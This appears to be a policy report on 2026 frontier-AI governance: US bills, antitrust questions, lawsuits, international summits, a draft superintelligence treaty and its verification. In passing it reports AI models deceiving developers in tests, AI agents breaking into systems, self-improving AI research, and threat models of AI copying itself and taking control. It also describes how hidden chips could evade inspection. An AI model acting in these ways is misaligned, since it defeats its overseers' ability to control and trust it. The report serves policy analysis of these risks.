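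John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask on 16 September for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. His bill would require an off switch controlled by AI companies, not the government. Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

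Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that some feared Republicans would push through a "lame-duck" bill between the election and the arrival of the new Congress. A Democrat who wanted strict rules could reasonably prefer no law in 2026 to a weak one that overrode the states. That choice makes less sense for someone who thinks, as Marks does, that the danger could arrive within a few years.

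On 16 September, a broad coalition including the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to propose a minimum standard for whatever Congress did next. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups say advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks". They ask for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further.

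### The bills that came first

Most of the ideas that Congress discussed that autumn predated Coxon's resignation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a testing bill in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would cover loss of control. A year later Hawley was still recommending the bill to colleagues.

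The FRONTIER Act also came before the resignation. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

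Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they took seven weeks to turn a draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

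The July bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess them. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including loss of control and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government could suspend a model's development as well as its release, but the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925*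 lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

Lieu and Moran's off-switch bill, which goes further than Kennedy's version by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown, is also older than the resignation. But the idea gained support that autumn. Hashim and Irwin reported that by 9 October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

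### The Sanders and Casar ban

By 4 September, before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced their bill to ban superintelligence. They published it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill defines what it would ban in two ways, as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains and as AI capable of destroying humanity.

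The ban would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A separate pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would submit their plans before building a model and would need the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Casar said some people in the industry opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

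Like Sobel's bill in Britain, the American bill restricts abilities that could lead to superintelligence. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The list of precursors may be too broad. Models already deceive people in some safety tests, so a strict reading could outlaw products that millions of people use. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A regulator could avoid that by setting a threshold for how well and how often a model deceives, but companies would then dispute it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the letter to the Senate, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach".

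### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI compared

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. On 3 December Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package on frontier AI, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

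| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Approval before release | Government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a model |
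| Recursive self-improvement | A category of catastrophic risk | No direct limit | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Main sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |

The differences matter most for unreleased models. Suppose a company has a system that does most of its AI research and is designing its own successor. MONITOR's approval requirement applies at release, which might come too late. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the system before the company used it internally. CAISI could also require the company to keep people in charge of the research and to stay within a set rate of progress. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

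SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim could seek compensation even if nobody at the developer had wanted the attack. This would give companies a reason to prevent such incidents. Liability can't do as much to prevent extinction, since no company could pay for the damage and nobody would be alive to sue.

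The July version of FRONTIER overrode some state laws, while the November version leaves stronger state laws in force and lists recursive self-improvement as a risk. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the July version, was no longer a co-author in November, though Trahan said they were still talking. The resignation may have contributed to these changes, but METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work is a more direct explanation for the new risk category. The Democrats had also won the election a few weeks before Trahan released the new text, so they had less need to compromise with Republicans on state laws.

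Schiff's bill is more plausibly a result of the events of September. He wrote about that week's warnings within days and introduced MONITOR less than three months later, though he had already been working on AI bills. The safest conclusion is that the resignation led to public positions, the third of the six steps, and helped speed up the fourth, drafted text. Congress had adopted none of the three proposals by 4 December.

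### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would not require the organisations that evaluate models to hold a licence, so a regulator would have no licence to take away from an evaluator that went easy on the companies paying it. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove for a danger that has never occurred. If a model had deceived its developer in some tests but had not yet harmed anyone, officials might be sure it was unsafe and still lose the case.

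The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. OpenAI had given way just as quickly over its exit agreements in 2024, and in both cases the company gave up little. Three months before the leak, Anthropic had said publicly that governments should eventually be able to slow or block dangerous models. The leak let legislators compare that position with the text Anthropic's lobbyists were offering. Without the leak, a legislator whose staff were short of time might have used that text as a starting point.

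### Can companies legally slow down together?

Coxon had asked the industry to coordinate, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, they would keep better products from customers, much as two carmakers would if they agreed to postpone a new engine.

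Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors who agree not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The court replied that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

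Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies did not need to wait for one to work on safety. Both could be right, because sharing a method for detecting deception in models is much less likely to break the law than agreeing on a date to stop training.

On 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would normally have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives do not amount to one. The law also protects competitors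 who jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered a question about AI. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because a handful of companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use those talks to keep out smaller rivals. But guidance would protect companies less than an exemption would. Companies could learn from it what the Justice Department will not challenge, but customers could still sue them.

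The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his AI order, already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Companies could also avoid antitrust claims if Congress ordered all of them to slow down, because each would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. That is a strong argument for limits like those in SAFE, which would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary pause.

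A second lawsuit made nearly the opposite complaint. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge may be reluctant to halt that development under a general consumer law while Congress is considering bills on the same subject.

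Both lawsuits use executives' public statements as evidence against their companies. Company lawyers may now advise executives to say less about extinction and about slowing down. If they do, legislators and reporters will have to rely more on people who leave the companies, as Coxon did.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will control both chambers, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. In October Maria Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In November Casar named as a priority a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than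 the measure he had introduced with Sanders.

A select committee on AI is probably the easiest step. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan one in the week of the resignation, and Lieu had privately suggested the idea to House Democratic leaders. The House can set one up by majority vote without the Senate or the president. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance, but Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided. Some members worried that the committee would take work away from existing ones. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it anyway, because the panel could "do that work for me". It would give Congress a group of members and staff with time to learn the subject, though select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor.

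Passing a law will be much harder. Trump still opposed strict regulation in November, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the Democrats hold 258 House seats, as NBC projected, they would need 32 Republicans to reach the required 290 votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have a majority but fewer than 60 seats. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. The sponsors could instead attach their text to a bill that Trump wants to sign, as the supporters of chip controls did with the defence bill.

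SAFE would also take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Even if the bill passed in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, while the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI that is better than the best human researchers before the end of 2027.

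## International action from the Bletchley summit to the Paris Call

A ban in one country does not bind developers in others. The limits in the SAFE AI Act would not apply to a company in China, and the British government rejected a shutdown power in 2026 partly because other countries could develop the same models. Governments could deal with this by agreeing on common limits. They have held AI summits since November 2023 and signed several declarations, but they have not agreed on any binding limit on frontier models.

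### How Britain came to host a summit

In late March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and planned no new law. A week earlier the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. On 13 April the Financial Times ran an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, about the race to build "God-like AI". He thought it could bring "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Miotti quotes Hogarth's complaint that a few private companies were making decisions, without democratic oversight, that might affect every life on Earth.

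On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement after the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement six days later. In early June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government named Hogarth as head of a new taskforce with £100 million to spend.

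Hogarth went from writing a newspaper essay to running a government taskforce in about nine weeks, and he used the post to recruit researchers who could test frontier models. The essay seems to have influenced his appointment more than the decision to hold a summit, for which it was probably not the main reason. Sunak had just heard similar warnings from the company heads and wanted Britain to lead on technology after Brexit. A summit was also much easier to arrange than a law, since it imposed nothing on anyone.

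The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that difficulty in controlling the models was one possible cause. They did not mention extinction or promise to limit anything.

Before the summit, Miotti suggested that an "adequate" one would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems, and an "excellent" one would set the limits. By that standard Bletchley was inadequate. But the standard left out institutions, which turned out to be the summit's most lasting result.

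### What lasted, and what faded

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test frontier models. Its researchers examine whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and whether it could evade human control. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and others set up similar institutes; the American one is now called CAISI. The British institute depends on companies for access to their models and cannot stop a release. ControlAI's *How to Help* describes such institutes as purely advisory but natural candidates for regulatory power.

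Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries nominated advisers to the report. It recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. It gives officials in small countries an account of the evidence on loss of control that does not come from a company or a campaign group.

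At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Nobody could enforce these promises, but California and New York later required safety frameworks by law.

After Seoul, the summits moved away from catastrophic risk. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and focused on investment, jobs and access. Vice President Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A few days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept working on loss of control, however, and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. The New Delhi summit of February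 2026 dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits to more countries. The network that links the institutes has also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

| Text | US | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks of frontier models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
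| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Access and development |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Oversight of frontier models |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Testing, shutdown and incident reports |

Only two of these texts have both powers' signatures, and neither would have required much of them. The two texts from the autumn of 2026 would require more, and neither power has signed either one.

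### What a binding treaty would contain

Campaigners began drafting treaties around the time of the Bletchley summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Researchers at MIRI published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would promise not to build superintelligence "by any means", and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement from building it.

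The draft has five main parts.

- **Compute limits.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22 and let inspectors monitor them.
- **Chip tracking.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory.
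- **Research limits.** Members would ban research that makes training much more efficient or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Inspection.** An international technical body would monitor the declared facilities and could demand to visit a suspicious undeclared one. Members would protect whistleblowers.
- **Responses to violations.** Members could impose sanctions and, in an extreme case, sabotage or destroy a facility.

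The figure of 16 chips has a practical basis. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15 and would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. A university laboratory could therefore keep a small cluster without being able to break the cap in any useful time.

The cap is strict: DeepSeek's V3 used about three times as much computing power in training as it would allow, and Meta's Llama 3.1 about 38 times as much. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe, but companies could not train new ones above the cap. The research limits are meant to stop better training methods from making the cap less effective. They are also the part most likely to fail in an American court, since the First Amendment probably protects published algorithms.

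The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and tried to stop others from getting them. MIRI's researchers want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, and they worry that someone could do so by accident. They therefore ask for duties beyond the NPT's, which mainly require countries not to help others get the bomb. A single failure would also be much more serious than under the NPT, which survived North Korea's nuclear tests. If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty on superintelligence would collapse the first time someone broke it and succeeded in building superintelligence.

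### Why verification is the hard part

If a government stops training AI while a rival secretly continues, it could lose its lead or, if MIRI is right, everyone could die. It therefore has little reason to sign an agreement to stop unless it can check what the rival is doing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

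Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which give off radiation and are hard to make. AI inspectors would find the same chips in a data centre training a forbidden model as in one answering customers' questions. They would have to find out where all the chips are and what they are being used for.

New chips are fairly easy to count because few factories make them. But millions of chips are already in circulation, and smugglers have had years of practice. A government that hid 500 H100s in about 63 servers could reach the cap of 10^24 in 58 days, and the servers' electricity use would not stand out in an industrial area. The same servers would need about 16 years to reach 10^26, a scale that xAI had already passed with Grok 3 by early 2025. Inspectors could therefore easily miss a small violation but would probably notice one large enough to match the leading models.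 How much protection this gives depends on the research limits, because a better training method would let the hidden servers do more.

Inspectors could use the snapshots that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 to check what declared chips are doing. The developer would hand over the snapshots with its training data and code. Inspectors would then repeat the training between two consecutive snapshots of their choice and see whether they got the same result. A developer that had used the chips for something else would have no genuine record to hand over.

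Another method is for inspectors to limit the connections between small groups of chips. Traditional training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a few chips can answer a customer's question by themselves. With limited connections, each group could still run a model, but all of them together could not train a new one. This method has become less reliable because developers now train models to reason by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts. Small groups of chips can produce those attempts separately, and from outside this looks much like serving customers.

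Research is harder to inspect than chips because a researcher can test an idea on a few machines and remember the result. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A model that can do AI research could also look for better training methods on chips that the treaty allows it to use for other work. In November 2025, MIRI's researchers thought their proposed limits would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken them. A year later, METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which suggests that the limits have begun to weaken.

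### Objections to a treaty

The most common objection is that the United States and China would never agree. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will does not exist today, but they can point out that enemies have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Good inspections did not make the treaty permanent, however. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

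The comparison is imperfect, because both sides in 1987 kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and risked little if the other cheated. A government has a stronger reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had if it believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, but almost no reason if it believes superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders. Whether a treaty is feasible therefore depends largely on both governments reaching the second of the six steps, belief.

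Secrecy is a more technical problem. Inspectors in a data centre might see military work, customers' files or the weights of a model worth billions of dollars. Britain and Norway began working on a similar problem for nuclear warheads in 2007. They built an instrument that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. A computer that both sides had checked could verify a training record in a similar way, by repeating part of the training inside the data centre and reporting only whether the result matched the record. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a government determined to cheat.

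A treaty could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Under Miotti's plan, only a single international project would be allowed to build the most advanced AI, and the people in charge of it might one day control a superintelligence. MIRI's draft avoids this by letting nobody build one. But its Article I would let only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a coalition led by two countries would decide who else could run a large data centre. A member could also abuse the inspections to spy on a competitor, or use the treaty as an excuse for an attack.

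Supporters can reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a handful of companies that no voter chose. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, agrees but proposes the opposite solution. He told the UN Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and asked for wider use of open-source tools, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Spreading AI more widely would limit what any one company could do with it, but would not address the risk from a system that nobody controls. Inspectors also cannot supervise a model once anyone can download it.

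Enforcement may be the weakest part of the draft treaty. Destroying a data centre in a small country would be an act of war, and destroying one in a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to start with the United States and China, which could then use trade and access to chips to pressure almost everyone else.

### The appeal to the Security Council

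Diplomacy on frontier AI resumed in September 2026, after the warnings by Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues. At the UN General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 September France convened a Security Council meeting, where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked governments to set safeguards for the AI their companies were building. Altman told them, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for loss of control and for ways to verify that countries keep their commitments. Bengio went further and called for licences for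 frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

Neither executive is reported to have asked the council for a cap on training. Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. OpenAI could follow that rule without the UN. The two men did not speak for the whole industry. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed.

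The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with new global governance. He had already rejected global governance at the New Delhi summit. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could give legal force to an agreement between them but could not replace one.

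### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's deadline

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted a smaller group at the Élysée Palace, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

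The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). So the signatories include two of the three companies with the strongest models, but neither of the governments with the most power over frontier developers.

The text names loss of control as a risk. Its most useful promise is that developers will install mechanisms to shut down their models "including during training and internal use". This matters because most measures that governments adopted or considered in 2026 apply only when a company releases a model. The signatories also agreed to share information about serious "AI control incidents" and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The later version adds verification to the list of areas that urgently need results.

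Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports "would help". The Call sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, the French think tank that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs, said it lacked teeth. In Seoul the companies had at least promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their own limits. A company that signed both texts could keep every promise in the Paris Call and still train a system it could not control, as long as the system's off switch worked in tests.

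UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the only deadline when he urged governments, at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He cannot compel them, and he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

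Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported that participants in the Barbados summit supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also asked for shared pools of chips so that poorer countries could use AI themselves, which shows what many governments would want in return. The NPT contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

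### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have also been talking directly. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

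If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might assume that the US military had sent them. A quick message through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. The channel would also give each government evidence about how often the other country's systems escape control, which might do more than any speech to convince them that the risk is real.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement extends a promise that Xi and President Biden made in 2024 about the use of nuclear weapons. It covers military uses of AI and does not restrict what companies build. Trump rejected global AI regulation that week,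 while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Who can act in China

Xi and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, could order a Chinese developer to stop training a model without passing a law or worrying about a lawsuit. Below them, the Cyberspace Administration has the most direct power. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the agency before offering most generative AI services to the public. China therefore already requires the pre-release approval that American legislators are still debating. The assessments have dealt mostly with political content, but officials could add tests for loss of control without creating a new system.

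Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for several years. In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework that describes a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. The committee gave these risks more attention in a second version a year later. In early 2025 the government added AI safety incidents to its national emergency plan, and in April Xi told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

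These texts are more explicit about losing control than most American policy, but they don't show that China would accept limits on training. The government wants AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and nobody can take those back. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". Chinese leaders might see a strict cap on training as one more attempt to hold their companies back, especially while US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Xi also risks little by calling for cooperation as long as Trump refuses it.

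The three groups that put pressure on Western governments have fewer ways to influence China's. A reporter there cannot easily embarrass a company that the Party wants to protect, and legislators rarely oppose the leadership. Scientists have better access. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has signed several statements on loss of control of AI with Bengio and Hinton after private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Policy researchers abroad can support such meetings and work with Chinese colleagues on verification, which governments on both sides would need before they could trust a treaty.

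### What middle powers can do

Two days before the Security Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement for other governments to sign. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and so did the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory tests before companies deploy frontier models. It also asks UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain levels of ability.

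That institution would do part of what MIRI's technical body is supposed to do. But the signatories asked only to explore the institution, so the proposal is at the third of the six steps, public position. The draft treaty has reached the fourth step, though no government has proposed it.

Some of these countries can back their words with control over parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch government can block exports of ASML's machines, and ASML depends on German companies for its mirrors and lasers. Japan makes other essential chipmaking equipment, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Together they could make chip tracking a condition of supply. This would be very risky, because Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding the American parts that ASML's machines contain. So far, the Dutch have blocked exports mainly at the request of the United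 States.

Countries that host data centres can inspect them under their own laws. The European Union can also set conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million people, as it has in the AI Act. ControlAI says nothing in the Act would meaningfully prevent superintelligence, but the EU could amend the Act.

Middle powers can also prepare the methods that a treaty would need. Norway has never had nuclear weapons, yet it helped Britain develop the warhead instrument. Canada, Norway and Britain could test chip inspections on one another's data centres now and publish the results. If an accident later persuaded Washington and Beijing to negotiate, they would already have a tested method, much as the White House already had CAISI in the summer of 2026.

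These countries cannot replace the United States and China. In 1997 Canada led negotiations for a treaty banning landmines, and the treaty reduced the use of mines around the world even without the United States, Russia or China. A ban on superintelligence that left out the countries most likely to build it would achieve much less. Supporters of a ban may have their best chance to involve both powers in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, to which both belong. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the G20 meetings and seek a single set of global standards.
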